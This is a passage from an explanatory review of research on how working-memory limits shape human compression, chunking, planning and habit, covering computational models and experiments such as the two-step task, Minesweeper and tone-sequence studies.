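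The network arrived at two heuristics that psychologists had already proposed. Given the attributes' order of importance, it used only the most important one. Given only the direction of each effect, for example that size raises the rent and distance lowers it, it weighted all the attributes equally. Without either kind of information, it weighted several attributes according to what it had learned about them. In three experiments, people's strategies changed in the same way with the information they had. The heuristics came from a limit combined with helpful prior information, so the limit does not always make one simple rule the best choice.

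In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) used a similar limit to explain why people have both habits and deliberate control. Their model contains two networks. One learns a default way of behaving and incurs a cost for every bit of its description. The other chooses the actions and incurs a cost whenever it departs from the default. Training maximises, roughly,

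reward − cost of departing from the default − description length of the default.

The default network therefore learns simple behaviour that works in many situations, and the second network overrides it when the reward is large enough to justify it. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading words is much more common than naming ink colours, so it becomes the default and people need control to suppress it. In a two-stage decision task, the default network behaved like a habit learner and the second network behaved more like a planner.

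In both models, pressure for a short description produced simple rules. This is consistent with the compression argument, in which such pressure leads a network to search, because Hubinger and colleagues expected that mainly for varied tasks that no simple rule covers. In these laboratory tasks, a simple rule scores well. The results do show that a short description doesn't necessarily produce a general search procedure, since the compressed part of the model by Moskovitz and colleagues is the habit.

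### Subgoals and partial maps

Other models assume that people plan, and calculate how they should do so given that planning takes computation. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to explain how people choose subgoals. The planner in the model is designed to find short routes with little computation.

Subgoals reduce the number of sequences a planner has to consider. If there are three options at each step and the goal is eight steps away, there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible sequences. If the planner knows a good halfway point, it has to consider only 3^4 = 81 sequences to get there and another 81 to get from there to the goal. Going through a subgoal can make the route longer, so a good set of subgoals saves a lot of searching without causing many detours.

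Correa and colleagues worked out the best subgoals for all 11,117 networks of eight places in which each place can be reached from the others. They then asked 806 people to choose subgoals on 30 of these networks. The choices agreed better with the researchers' model than with two other theories of optimal subgoals. They agreed best with a simpler rule, which is to choose a place that lies on many of the shortest routes, such as a bridge between two halves of a town. The model helps explain why this rule works, but people may follow it without weighing computational costs.

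The scarce resource is computation, as in Griffiths's account of subgoals. Subgoals also leave less to hold in mind, but the model can explain them without a small working memory.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) studied a limit closer to working memory. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, they proposed that people choose which parts of a problem to include in their mental map before or while they plan. The value of a partial map is the value of the plan it leads to in the real world, minus a penalty for each item included. Suppose a maze has three obstacles. The first blocks the direct route, and a planner who ignores it will walk five extra steps. The other two are out of the way. If the penalty for each item is equal to one extra step, the best map includes only the first obstacle.

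In the experiments, people planned routes through mazes and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of obstacles that the model included in its best map. This supports the idea that people adapt their picture of a problem to the plan they need, but it doesn't show how they do it. Finding the best partial map is harder than planning on the full one. Even seven obstacles give 2^7 = 128 partial maps to compare, so people must use some shortcut.

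Limits on planning can therefore make subgoals and simplified maps worthwhile. However, both models start with a planner with a goal, so neither can show that a limit makes planning better than a habit.

### Small capacity as the price of flexible representations

In the models so far, the memory limit is assumed and behaviour is derived from it. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues instead argue that people can hold only a few items in mind because they represent the world in a way that lets them generalise. The title is a reply to George Miller, who suspected that the repeated appearance of the number seven was a coincidence.

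A display might contain coloured squares in 256 possible colours and 256 possible positions. A separate code for each combination would require 65,536 codes (256 × 256). A person who has one code for each colour and one for each position needs only 512, and she can represent a purple square in the corner even if she has never seen one there. Frankland and colleagues call such codes compositional. It also helps if similar things have similar codes, because someone who knows that red berries are poisonous can then be wary of orange ones.

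Both features make it harder to keep several things apart. The same four codes, for yellow, green, left and right, are active whether the yellow square is on the left and the green one on the right or the other way round. She also needs a way to connect each colour with its position, which psychologists call binding. And if the codes for red and orange are similar, a little noise can turn one into the other. Suppose a code consists of 1,000 binary digits and has to cover about 1,000 shades arranged along a line. If neighbouring shades differ by a single digit, one error is enough to confuse them, whereas two unrelated random codes would differ in about 500 digits.

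Frankland and colleagues simulated this trade-off. Their agent had to judge which of two items was more similar to a third, and to identify a particular item in a set of up to 256. The codes for each item already tied its two features together, so binding was not the obstacle. When all the codes were almost completely distinct, the agent could identify any of the 256 items, which takes 8 bits, but it judged similarity badly. As similar features received more similar codes, its similarity judgments improved up to a point, while its identification score fell to at most about 3 bits, however large the set. That is close to the 2.5 bits Miller reported for tones.

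This result depends on noise, although a tiny amount is enough. Without noise, completely distinct codes would be best for both tasks. An earlier version of the simulation had no noise term, but the trade-off still appeared because the computer rounded away very small differences. The researchers discovered this later and took it as a sign that the effect is robust.

They also built a neural network that stores which features belong together on each trial. It remembered three or four coloured squares almost perfectly and then got much worse, as people do. With tones, it levelled off at about 2.5 bits. The fit is impressive because the team based the codes on measurements of neurons and of how finely people distinguish colours and tones. But networks of this kind can store only a limited number of patterns before mixing them up, so some of the limit may come from the choice of network. A version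 with a different binding mechanism gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern.

In an earlier draft, Frankland, Webb and Cohen divided the parameters of such a system into slow ones, which store the reusable features, and fast ones, which record how those features are currently combined. This is roughly the distinction between long-term store and working state. People can get around the small capacity by practising a combination until it has its own code, like a chunk. That takes time, and the new code is less useful for other combinations.

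On this account, people need reusable codes because they have limited time to learn and can't see every combination in advance. A small working memory is a consequence of those codes, so being able to hold more items would not remove the reason for generalising. Frankland and colleagues predict that an AI model that generalises well to new combinations will have trouble handling many of them at once, even if it has an enormous number of weights. They cite vision-language models that mix up the features of different objects. If this difficulty comes from codes interfering with each other, a million tokens of context would not solve it.

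Frankland and colleagues show in simulations that general codes can cause a small capacity, but they don't rule out other causes. They accept, for instance, that the energy the brain uses to represent things precisely may also contribute.

### Why the predictions diverge

The models disagree largely because they limit different things.

| Model | What is limited | What this favours |
|---|---|---|
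| Simon and Newell | Short-term memory, thinking speed and the speed of long-term storage | Selective search that returns to a base position |
| Lai and Gershman | Information about the situation used in each decision | Frequent actions and habits |
| Binz and colleagues | Description length of the network's weights | Heuristics suited to what the person already knows |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Description length of the default behaviour, and departures from it | Habits, with control where habits do badly |
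| Correa and colleagues | Computation spent on search | Subgoals |
| Ho and colleagues | Number of items in the planner's map | Plans that leave out irrelevant detail |
| Frankland and colleagues | Opportunities to learn each combination | Reusable codes, with a small capacity as the result |

A driver in an unfamiliar town would behave differently under each kind of limit. If she can use little information about her location, she will take her usual exit too often, whether she learned it from a table or worked it out on a map. If her procedure has to be short, a rule such as "follow the signs to the centre" is attractive, unless she has enough destinations to justify a map. If searching takes too much effort, she can aim first for a landmark such as a bridge, or memorise the trips she makes most often. If she can keep only a few streets in mind, she will plan using only those.

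None of these models shows that a memory limit of a few items makes goal-directed search better than a large set of stored rules. Simon and Newell, Correa and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues study people who are already searching. In models that allow either habits or planning, such as those of Lai and Gershman and of Moskovitz and colleagues, tighter limits push behaviour towards habits.

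## Experiments on how people compress what they hold in mind

People with too much to remember can sometimes keep all of it in mind by compressing it. The compression can be lossless, so that they can recover every detail, or lossy, as when they remember two similar greens as the same green. Experiments show that people do both, but it is less clear how much of the compression happens in working memory itself, because long-term memory can also fill in what working memory has lost.

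### Runs of digits and pairs of colours

Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's magic about magic numbers?*, defined a chunk as one unit of a list after it has been compressed into the shortest possible code. They tested this with lists of digits, some of which contained runs such as 1234 or 7531, where the digits go up or down by a constant step. According to Coglode's *Chunking*, a summary of the work, 48 people saw 100 lists.

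Mathy and Feldman measured how much is left to remember after compression by adding up log2(1 + L) for all the runs in a list, where L is the number of digits in a run. The list 12347531 has two runs of four digits, so its total is 2 × log2(5), or about 4.6. Eight digits that a person has to store separately total 8 × log2(2) = 8. The number of digits people could repeat depended on the list's compressed length. The limit was three or four chunks, equivalent to about seven digits in a list of typical regularity, which would reconcile Cowan's number with Miller's.

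Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009), in *Compression in Visual Working Memory*, taught people new regularities instead of using ones they already knew, such as runs of digits. Twenty people each completed 600 trials. On every trial they saw eight colours for one second, arranged as four circles with a smaller circle inside each. A second later, they had to say which colour had been at one of the eight locations. Half of the people saw random combinations. For the other half, each colour had a regular partner, such as red inside blue, and about 80% of the pairs they saw were regular.

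After a correction for guessing, the group with random colours remembered 2.7 colours on average. The group with regular pairs reached 5.4 by the ninth block of 60 trials, then dropped to 3.0 in the tenth, when the researchers made the colours random. A second experiment, with 20 more people, placed the paired colours side by side as separate objects, and the average was 5.4 in the ninth block and 3.3 in the tenth.

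An efficient code gives short labels to common things, as Morse code does with its single dot for E. In the experiment by Brady and colleagues, each regular pair of colours had a probability of about 0.215, so an ideal code needs −log2(0.215), or 2.2 bits, to store it. If all 56 possible pairs are equally likely, each one takes log2(56), or 5.8 bits. Brady and colleagues estimated that people held about 10 bits throughout the experiment, even while the number of colours they remembered nearly doubled and then fell again. The figure of 10 bits assumes that a colour on its own takes three bits, but the finding that the total stayed constant does not depend on that assumption. A model in which each pair takes up either one chunk or two fitted the data almost as well, so the experiment does not settle whether the limit is on bits or on chunks.

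### A shorter code or a better guess

People's errors suggest that they weren't just guessing from the regular pairs. Someone who remembered only that the outer circle was blue could guess that the inner one was red, and so get the same score without compressing anything. But people who did this would often have answered "red" when blue surrounded some other colour. When people were wrong about an irregular pair, they named the neighbouring colour's regular partner only 9% of the time, less than the 14% expected by chance.

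Memory for the irregular pairs also improved. In the second experiment, people remembered 4.9 colours when tested on an irregular pair among regular ones, compared with 3.4 when all the pairs were random. This is good evidence for compression because it suggests that the regular pairs took up less room in memory, leaving more for the irregular ones.

Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, suggested another explanation, that a person may hold only a label for a familiar set of colours and retrieve the colours from long-term memory when she needs them. Working memory would then contain no more colours than before. This is close to Miller's recoding.

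Norris and Kalm (2021) argue in *Chunking and data compression in verbal short-term memory* that most chunking effects for words come from reconstruction. Suppose someone hears a list that includes "fish" and "chips", and her memory of the second word fades until she has only its first sound. She can restore the word because she knows the phrase. The phrase took up as much room in working memory as any other two words, and long-term knowledge helped only when she restored the missing word. Norris and Kalm accept that people also sometimes use a shorter code.

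Recall of the other words in the list can distinguish between these explanations. If a familiar phrase takes up less room in memory, people should remember more of the other words too, whereas reconstruction should mainly help them recall the phrase itself. In six experiments, Norris, Kalm and Hall, in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, found results that fitted reconstruction for two-word phrases and compression for three-word phrases. They suggest that recoding takes effort that is not worthwhile for a two-word phrase. They also see the improvement with irregular colour pairs as an early sign of real compression, but point out that Mathy and Feldman never explained how the compression of digits would work.

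Reconstruction less easily explains how people remember combinations they have never seen before. In *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression*, Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy gave untrained people new sequences of items that were related to varying degrees. People could repeat about three items when a sequence had no structure, and more as the structure increased. They must have found the structure within seconds, although they still relied on long-term knowledge of the features that the items shared. In *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026) have since proposed a theoretical model of how temporary changes in the connections between neurons could group unfamiliar items, but they built many parts of the mechanism in by hand.

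### Throwing detail away

When material has no regularities to exploit, people can still save room by remembering it less exactly. *Chunking as a rational strategy for lossy data compression* (Nassar, Helmers and Frank, 2017) models a memory with a fixed number of bits. Suppose that memory has 15 bits for five colours on a colour wheel. With three bits per colour, it can place each one in one of eight slices, each 45 degrees wide. If two of the colours are similar, it can store a single colour for both. Only four colours then share the 15 bits, so three of them can have four bits each and slices of 22.5 degrees. This makes the memory of the merged colours slightly wrong but the memory of the others more exact.

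In simulations, merging colours made memory worse when there were only two, since there was room to store both well. It helped when there were five, particularly if some were similar. The researchers then showed people five coloured bars for a fifth of a second and, after a short delay, asked for the colour of the bar that had pointed in a given direction. People did better when the colours formed clusters, but they remembered the colours less precisely, as the model predicted. They also adjusted how much they merged in response to feedback on their answers. In data from earlier experiments, signs of merging grew stronger the more people had to remember, which suggests that merging is partly a response to limited memory.

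Compression may also be the normal way of remembering a scene. Chunharas and Brady (2026), in *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, reanalysed 137,986 trials from 11 datasets and concluded that people always compress a display, using clusters of similar items and the display's overall gist. This is a problem for both slot and shared-resource theories, because their standard models treat each item as stored independently.

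Engineers have a general theory of lossy compression, called rate-distortion theory, which psychologists use to explain memory errors. The rate is the number of bits available, and the distortion is the average cost of the errors. The theory gives the lowest distortion that any code can achieve at a given rate. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, when the cost is the square of the error, the typical error is at least

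σ × 2^(−R)

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity and R is the number of bits per item. Each extra bit halves the error.

Suppose a person has 6 bits for remembering the lengths of some lines, and the lengths have a standard deviation of 8 mm. With two lines, she has 3 bits for each and a typical error of 8 × 2^(−3) = 1 mm. With six lines, she has 1 bit for each and a typical error of 4 mm. The best code also shifts her memories towards the average length. With 1 bit per line, she will on average remember a line that is 8 mm longer than usual as 6 mm longer. With 3 bits, the shift almost disappears. This bias reduces her overall error, though it can look like carelessness. Policy compression applies the same mathematics to actions.

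The theory does not explain where the limit comes from. Some versions estimate a separate capacity for each number of items, but van den Berg and Ma (2018) object in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* that there is no principled reason to do so. They propose that people weigh the benefit of remembering precisely against the brain activity it takes, so the total amount they store can vary.

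### Sequences as short programs

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, proposed that people compress a sequence of high and low tones by storing it as something like a program, written in a small mental language. The language has instructions to keep the same tone, switch to the other one, and repeat any group of instructions, including a group that already contains a repeat. In the paper's measure of complexity, each instruction to keep or switch adds 2, and each digit of a repeat count adds 1.

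Take 16 tones that alternate, ABABABABABABABAB. The shortest program is

16 × [play the tone, then switch]

It has two instructions and a two-digit number, so its complexity is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The sequence AABBAABBAABBAABB becomes 8 × [2 × (play the tone), then switch]. This has two instructions and two one-digit numbers, so its complexity is also 6. The most irregular sequence in the experiment needed ten instructions and had a complexity of 23.

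Twenty-eight people listened to ten such sequences. They heard each one eight times, then pressed a key whenever they noticed a wrong tone in a later repetition. The researchers combined speed and errors into one score, measured in milliseconds. Averaged over listeners, the scores for the ten sequences had a correlation of 0.98 with complexity. Both sequences above were easy, while people caught only 41% of the wrong tones in the hardest sequences.

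Further experiments used shorter sequences. The effect of complexity shrank with length, even after the researchers allowed for how often one tone followed another:

| Tones in the sequence | People | Increase in the score for each unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 | 52 ms |
| 12 | 20 | 24 ms |
| 8 | 32 | 11 ms |
| 6 | 23 | 1 ms (no reliable effect) |

Six tones fit, or nearly fit, in working memory without compression, and people seem not to have needed a program to remember them. This is some of the best evidence that people compress in response to the limit on working memory. However, the shorter sequences also differed less in complexity, which makes an effect of complexity harder to find.

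Across all sequence lengths, program length predicted performance better than several other measures, including a version of Mathy and Feldman's formula that counts runs of identical tones. That formula treats ABABABAB as eight chunks, so it rates an easy sequence as hard. But the correlation of 0.98 overstates the fit, because it comes from group averages for ten sequences the researchers chose. For individual listeners in the experiments with sounds, the average correlation was 0.31. People also heard each sequence dozens of times, so part of what they learned may have reached long-term memory.

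Al Roumi, Marti and colleagues (2021), in *Mental compression of spatial sequences in human working memory*, found similar results with positions. Twenty people watched a dot visit all eight corners of an octagon in a fixed order. In one sequence it traced two squares, which a short program can describe: move two corners clockwise, four times, then start one corner further on and repeat. People missed fewer than 10% of misplaced dots in the simplest sequence and more than half in the most complex one. Every sequence visited the same eight corners once each, so they would have been equally hard if memory used one slot per dot. The researchers call the correlations with program length modest. They also found that rotations by three corners were harder than they had assumed in the language they used for these programs.

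Their recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed more directly what people were storing. In the sequences made of squares or arcs, the signals revealed whether the current dot was the first, second, third or fourth of its group, much like the counter in a program's loop. The irregular sequence produced no such pattern. The building blocks do not depend on advanced schooling. Amalric and colleagues (2017), in *The language of geometry*, found that five-year-olds and adults from different cultures, some with little formal education, quickly used simple rotations and symmetries. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, returned to 16-tone sequences and found that when people listened to sequences they had learned, brain activity increased with program length.

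### Remembering a route and planning one

According to the argument about human limits, people fall back on compact, reusable procedures. Instructions such as "repeat" and "switch" fit that description, since the same few cover tones, coloured patterns and positions. But a driver who stored a route as "turn left, then right, eight times" would still have memorised a route, and if a road closed, the short version would help no more than a list of 16 turns. The people in these experiments had to reproduce or recognise what they had seen or heard, not choose between ways of reaching a goal, so their results cannot show that a small working memory makes people plan instead of following habits.

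Some chunks behave like habits. Ertas and Gunseli (2026), in *Buy One, Get the Rest Free*, taught people four sets of three colours and then gave them memory tasks that required only one colour. Thinking of one colour activated the rest of its set, even in an experiment where this worsened their performance.

Finding a short program requires a kind of search, because a sequence of 16 tones can have tens of thousands of possible descriptions in the language that Planton and colleagues proposed. People appear to shorten this search by first grouping identical tones and then looking for a pattern among the groups. For example, the shortest program for ABBAAB is "switch, then stay", three times, with a complexity of 5, but it splits the pairs BB and AA. The best program that keeps those pairs together has a complexity of 9. Across the experiments, performance fitted the complexity of programs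 that keep such groups together better than the complexity of the shortest programs.

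## Experiments on how memory load changes people's strategies

In experiments, people with less working memory to spare mostly planned less. If a small working memory pushed people towards goal-directed search, they should have searched more. Psychologists reduce the working memory people have available by giving them a second task to do at the same time, such as remembering digits, or by hiding information they could otherwise look up. They also compare people with different capacities. Limited working memory does seem to affect how people divide a problem into parts, and the clearest evidence for this comes from the game Minesweeper.

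### Planning and habit in the two-step task

Many studies of planning and habit use the two-step task. A player chooses between two abstract shapes, and her choice takes her to one of two further pairs of shapes. She then chooses from that pair and either wins money or gets nothing. Suppose the left shape leads to the red pair 70% of the time and to the blue pair 30% of the time, and the right shape does the reverse. The chance of winning with each of the four final shapes drifts slowly, so she has to keep learning.

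Planning and habit lead to different choices after an uncommon move. Suppose a participant picks the left shape, which rarely leads to the blue pair, but this time it does and she wins. If she acts out of habit, she would tend to pick left again because it led to a reward, but if she plans, she would tend to pick the right shape because it is more likely to lead back to the blue pair.

| What happened in the last round | Habit favours | Planning favours |
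|---|---|---|
| Common move, win | Same first choice | Same first choice |
| Common move, no win | Other first choice | Other first choice |
| Uncommon move, win | Same first choice | Other first choice |
| Uncommon move, no win | Other first choice | Same first choice |

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes habit learning as gradually building a look-up table, or something similar, that gives the value of each action but doesn't show which shape leads where. Planning uses a model of those connections. The two differ in much the same way as the next-exit table and the map in the town with 100 places.

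In the original 2011 experiment, which Daw (2016) summarises, 17 people each played 201 rounds, and their choices fitted a mixture of planning and habit. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) then added a second task in some rounds to take up working memory. People relied more on habit in those rounds and used both strategies in the others, so the balance shifted from one round to the next. They also took longer to choose when their strategy required more computation.

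A companion study from the same year looked at stress. According to Daw's summary, the more people's levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, the less they planned. High working memory capacity protected planning from stress. But *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, a 2017 study, found no effect of stress on planning. Stress instead made participants more likely to avoid a choice that had just turned out badly, which is a change in habit learning.

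The result for memory load is the opposite of what the argument about human limits predicts, but the two-step task has weaknesses as a test of that argument. One is that planning barely improves a player's chance of winning. Suppose the best red shape wins 40% of the time and the best blue shape 60%. Choosing right first wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time, and choosing left wins 46%. Even a player who knows all the odds gains only eight percentage points, and real players have to estimate odds that keep changing. In simulations, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that planning did not improve performance on the task at all. So people under load may have stopped planning because it helped them little, rather than because they couldn't plan.

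It is also hard to be sure which strategy someone is using. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, note that some researchers argue that a sophisticated kind of habit learning can look like planning, while others argue that planning with mistaken beliefs about the task can look like habit. For instance, a player who misremembers which shape leads where could seem to have stopped planning when she is still doing it.

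### Three days of practice

In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) tested whether load still reduces planning once people know the task well. In their version of the second task, two digits of different physical sizes appeared above the first pair of shapes, for example a small 8 and a large 3. At the end of the round, players had to report which side had shown either the physically larger digit or the digit with the higher value. They didn't know which question they would get, so they had to remember both facts while they played.

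The researchers estimated how much each person relied on planning, on a scale from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). Among 22 people on their first day, the second task lowered this score by 0.12 on average. This group practised both tasks together every day, and by the third day their planning score under load had risen by 0.32. Another 23 people practised the two-step task alone for two days and did the second task for the first time on the third day. It made no detectable difference to their planning scores.

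A separate analysis of the same data found that, on the first day, the second task reduced the influence of planning on people's choices without increasing the influence of habit. The researchers were surprised that they could not detect any influence of habit in the rounds with digits. Choices in those rounds were also more random, so load may have partly made people less consistent rather than moving them from planning to another strategy.

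Practice may have freed up working memory. Recognising the shapes and recalling their values probably took less effort by the third day, which would have left more room for planning. Economides and colleagues also suggest that people may have learned to plan at the end of each round and store the result as an updated habit, so that the next choice needed only a quick look at the stored value. In Millidge's terms, this would be amortised optimisation, with a little direct optimisation after each round to keep the stored answers up to date. People's choices would look planned even though they did no planning at the time.

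Grosskurth, Bach, Economides and colleagues (2019) had 20 people play the two-step task over five sessions and found, in the words of their title, "No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control". This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because planning in that study rose only modestly, by 0.11, in rounds without digits. Still, the finding that practised people can plan under load rests mainly on 45 people from one laboratory.

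### Minesweeper with a small memory

In Minesweeper, a player has to work out which squares on a grid hide mines. The number on an open square is the number of mines in the adjacent squares. One number is often not enough to determine whether any of those squares hides a mine, so the player has to combine several.

In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 12 seven-by-seven boards, each with 10 mines and 12 to 19 squares left to solve. Testing every arrangement of mines on such a board would mean checking between 4,096 (2^12) and 524,288 (2^19) possibilities. People clearly don't do this, and the researchers wanted to know how people manage with a small memory.

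The first experiment had 114 participants, 11 of whom were excluded for poor or hasty play. The computer highlighted one square at a time, and the player decided whether it held a mine and then saw the correct answer. The answers stayed on the board for some players and disappeared for the others, who had to remember them or work them out again. Everyone solved half of the boards in an order that required little memory at each step, and the other half in an order that required more.

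Hiding the answers made no reliable difference at the start of a board, when there was little to remember. As the game went on, people who could not see their earlier answers did worse than those who could. The harder order lowered accuracy from the start, but people caught up if the answers stayed visible. The effect of order is a little harder to interpret, because a badly placed square can require a longer chain of deductions as well as more memory. The effect of hiding the answers is better evidence that memory limited performance, and it shows how much a visible record of one's own results can help.

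In the second experiment, 55 recruits could solve the squares in any order. They saw numbers only inside a three-by-three window, which they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track what they were looking at. People judged 92% of squares correctly and took 141 seconds per board on average.

Cheyette and colleagues compared this behaviour with a computer model that has a limited memory. The model starts with one number and lists the arrangements of mines that fit it. It then compares the information it would gain by adding a neighbouring number with the time this would take and the information it would push out of memory. If no addition is worthwhile by this measure, the model clears its memory and starts somewhere else.

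The memory limit is measured in bits. Suppose a 1 touches three unsolved squares. There are 2^3 = 8 possible arrangements of mines, and the three with exactly one mine fit. There are 56 ways to pick three arrangements out of eight, so a record of which ones fit takes log2(56), or 5.8 bits. If the 1 touches five unsolved squares, five out of 32 arrangements fit, and the record takes 17.6 bits.

The limit that best matched people's play was 13.8 bits, so the second record would be too big. The model then drops some of the arrangements at random, which is how it makes mistakes. If it keeps only the three that put the mine in the first, second or third square, the shorter record takes 12.3 bits and fits, but the fourth and fifth squares now look safe even though either could hold the mine.

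Open possibilities take up much more room in memory than settled facts. If a player knows where the mine is among the five squares, she needs only 5 bits, and once she has marked it on the board she doesn't need to remember it at all. So it makes sense for her to look for small groups of squares that she can settle completely. The people who solved DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT by always moving to the most constrained column used a similar strategy.

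The model closely matched the number of squares people had solved at each point in the game (a correlation of 0.98). It was less accurate about how long they looked at each square (0.54) and which squares they got wrong and when (0.49). The researchers then removed parts of the model and scored each version by the log probability it gave to people's actions in data it had not been fitted to. Removing the penalty for time lowered this score by 2,331. A version that ignored its own memory losses when choosing its next action scored 9,915 lower, and one with unlimited memory scored 30,544 lower.

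This is good evidence that people break a problem into parts they can hold in mind. It goes further than the models of subgoals and simplified maps by Correa and Ho and their colleagues, because it predicts which part a person will work on next and when they will give up on it. However, some of the memory demand came from the experiment itself, which showed only nine squares at a time, so players had to remember numbers that would stay visible on an ordinary Minesweeper board.

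All versions of the model solve the board by deduction, and none recognises familiar patterns, such as the row 1-2-1 along a straight edge, which experienced players learn to solve at sight. The comparison therefore shows how memory affects people who reason through a board, but it can't show whether a small memory made them reason instead of using stored patterns. A limit of 13.8 bits also makes each piece of reasoning smaller than it would be with more memory.

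### Leaving out parts of the search

People also save effort by ignoring some of the possibilities, which researchers call pruning. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 people to plan two to eight moves among six boxes. Each move gained or lost a certain amount. Each box had two exits, so with eight moves there were 2^8 = 256 sequences to compare.

People tended to stop evaluating a sequence of moves when they reached a large loss. This saves a lot of work, because stopping at a large loss on the first of eight moves removes 128 of the 256 sequences. But it can also hide the better route. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70, while another gains 20 twice, for a total of 40. Someone who stops at the loss never considers the 140 gain that makes the first route better.

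Huys and colleagues varied how much money people lost by pruning, which meant ignoring whatever lay beyond a large loss. In one group the large loss was 140, and pruning did no harm because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other groups the large loss was 100 or 70, and people pruned just as much even though it cost them money. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as gains, but this did not explain the pruning. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex that people do not adjust to the problem. They did not vary memory load, so the experiment does not show whether pruning has anything to do with working memory.

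Another way to save effort is to plan a few steps ahead and rely on habit for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". The value of a choice is then

reward at step 1 + … + reward at step k + habitual value of the position reached

where k is the number of steps a person can afford to simulate. A planner with k = 2 might foresee a loss of 20 and a gain of 40, and remember that the position she would reach has usually been worth about 50. She would value the route at 70 without looking any further. Keramati and colleagues found that people with less time to decide planned fewer steps ahead. On this account, a shortage of time or memory lowers k, and stored values take over more of the work.

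*Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* (Amir, Tyomkin and Hart, 2022) is a larger study of how people search in a game. The researchers gave 915 people a position in a version of noughts and crosses with a bigger board and a longer winning row. Participants had to find a move that would force a win for X within three to five moves. They could first try out moves for both sides on the screen, and the researchers recorded every one.

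A standard search program had to examine 49 positions to solve the easiest board and 97,098 to solve the hardest, about 2,000 times as many. People tried between 21 and 40 moves on average, and this number was almost unrelated to difficulty. Their success rate fell by only a factor of two or three on the hard boards.

They did this partly by judging which squares looked promising, for example because several possible rows crossed there. They also focused on rows through their own previous move, which Amir and colleagues call a "shutter". The shutter made people more likely to miss the opponent's winning moves. In simulations, however, a narrow shutter beat the alternatives under most conditions, and it also helped neural networks win when their computation was limited.

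The shutter helped networks, which suggests that limited computation is enough to make it useful, whatever a player's working memory. Participants could also see the current position on the screen, so they had less to remember than someone playing in their head. Some may simply have wanted to finish quickly, since they were online workers doing a paid task.

### Exploring when earlier results disappear

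If the argument about human limits is right, people with less memory should also lean more on general rules. *In search of lost memories* (Ten, Sakaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment in which 197 people searched a grid of 121 squares for high rewards, with 25 clicks per round. Neighbouring squares had similar rewards, so a good result was a reason to try nearby. In half the rounds each reward stayed visible, and in the other half it disappeared after 0.4 seconds. Searching here meant trying squares to find out their rewards, which is different from planning a sequence of steps in one's head.

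When the rewards disappeared, people searched closer to their previous click and made fewer long jumps, but they did not return to the same square significantly more often. They earned slightly less at the start of a round, but the overall difference in reward was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had predicted a clear difference. They had also expected memory load to do more harm to people with low working memory capacity, but found no sign of that. People with higher capacity earned more whether or not the rewards stayed visible.

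Ten and colleagues fitted a model that estimates how far people generalise from one square to its neighbours. The estimate did not change reliably with memory load. If scarce memory made people rely more on a general rule such as "good squares are close together", the estimate might well have risen. Instead, people under load gave relatively more weight to recent and surprising results. The test was mild, since people needed only a rough memory of where the good squares were, and the researchers suspect that the load was too light.

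### People and animals with different capacities

People with a higher working memory capacity tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. A simple version of the argument would predict the reverse, because people with the smallest capacity would be under the most pressure to develop general methods. The correlation does not establish that higher capacity causes better scores, since both could depend on something else, such as control of attention.

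DeCaro and Beilock (2010) describe some problems that people solve better when they have less ability to control their attention, and others, such as modular arithmetic, where more working memory capacity helps. To check whether 34 = 18 (mod 4), a person subtracts 18 from 34 and sees whether 4 divides the result. Since 16 / 4 = 4, the statement is true. A shortcut is to answer "true" whenever all the numbers are even. This requires no intermediate results, but it gives the wrong answer for 34 = 20 (mod 4), because 14 / 4 = 3.5.

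Beilock and DeCaro found in 2007 that people with a higher working memory capacity were more likely to do the full calculation and got more answers right. Under pressure to perform well, these people used shortcuts more and became less accurate. The researchers then gave people problems about measuring out water with jars. A long formula always worked, but some problems also had a simple solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, a person can get 20 units as 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, or just as 23 − 3. Without pressure, people with a lower capacity found the simple solution more often than those with a higher capacity.

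The jar problems give the argument some support, because people with less working memory chose the shorter procedure. But that procedure was less general, since 23 − 3 worked for only some of the problems and the long formula worked for all of them. People with less working memory seem to favour methods that are easy to carry out, which can be less general than the methods they replace.

Comparisons between species are even harder to interpret. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could remember the positions of numerals flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second better than university students could. Cook and Wilson replied in 2010 that Ayumu had practised far more than the students, and that people who also practised could match him. It is therefore unclear whether chimpanzees have a larger or smaller capacity than people for this kind of material.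 Even if we knew, we could infer little about planning, because the two species differ in so many other ways, including language and teaching.

### A limit for an hour and a limit for life

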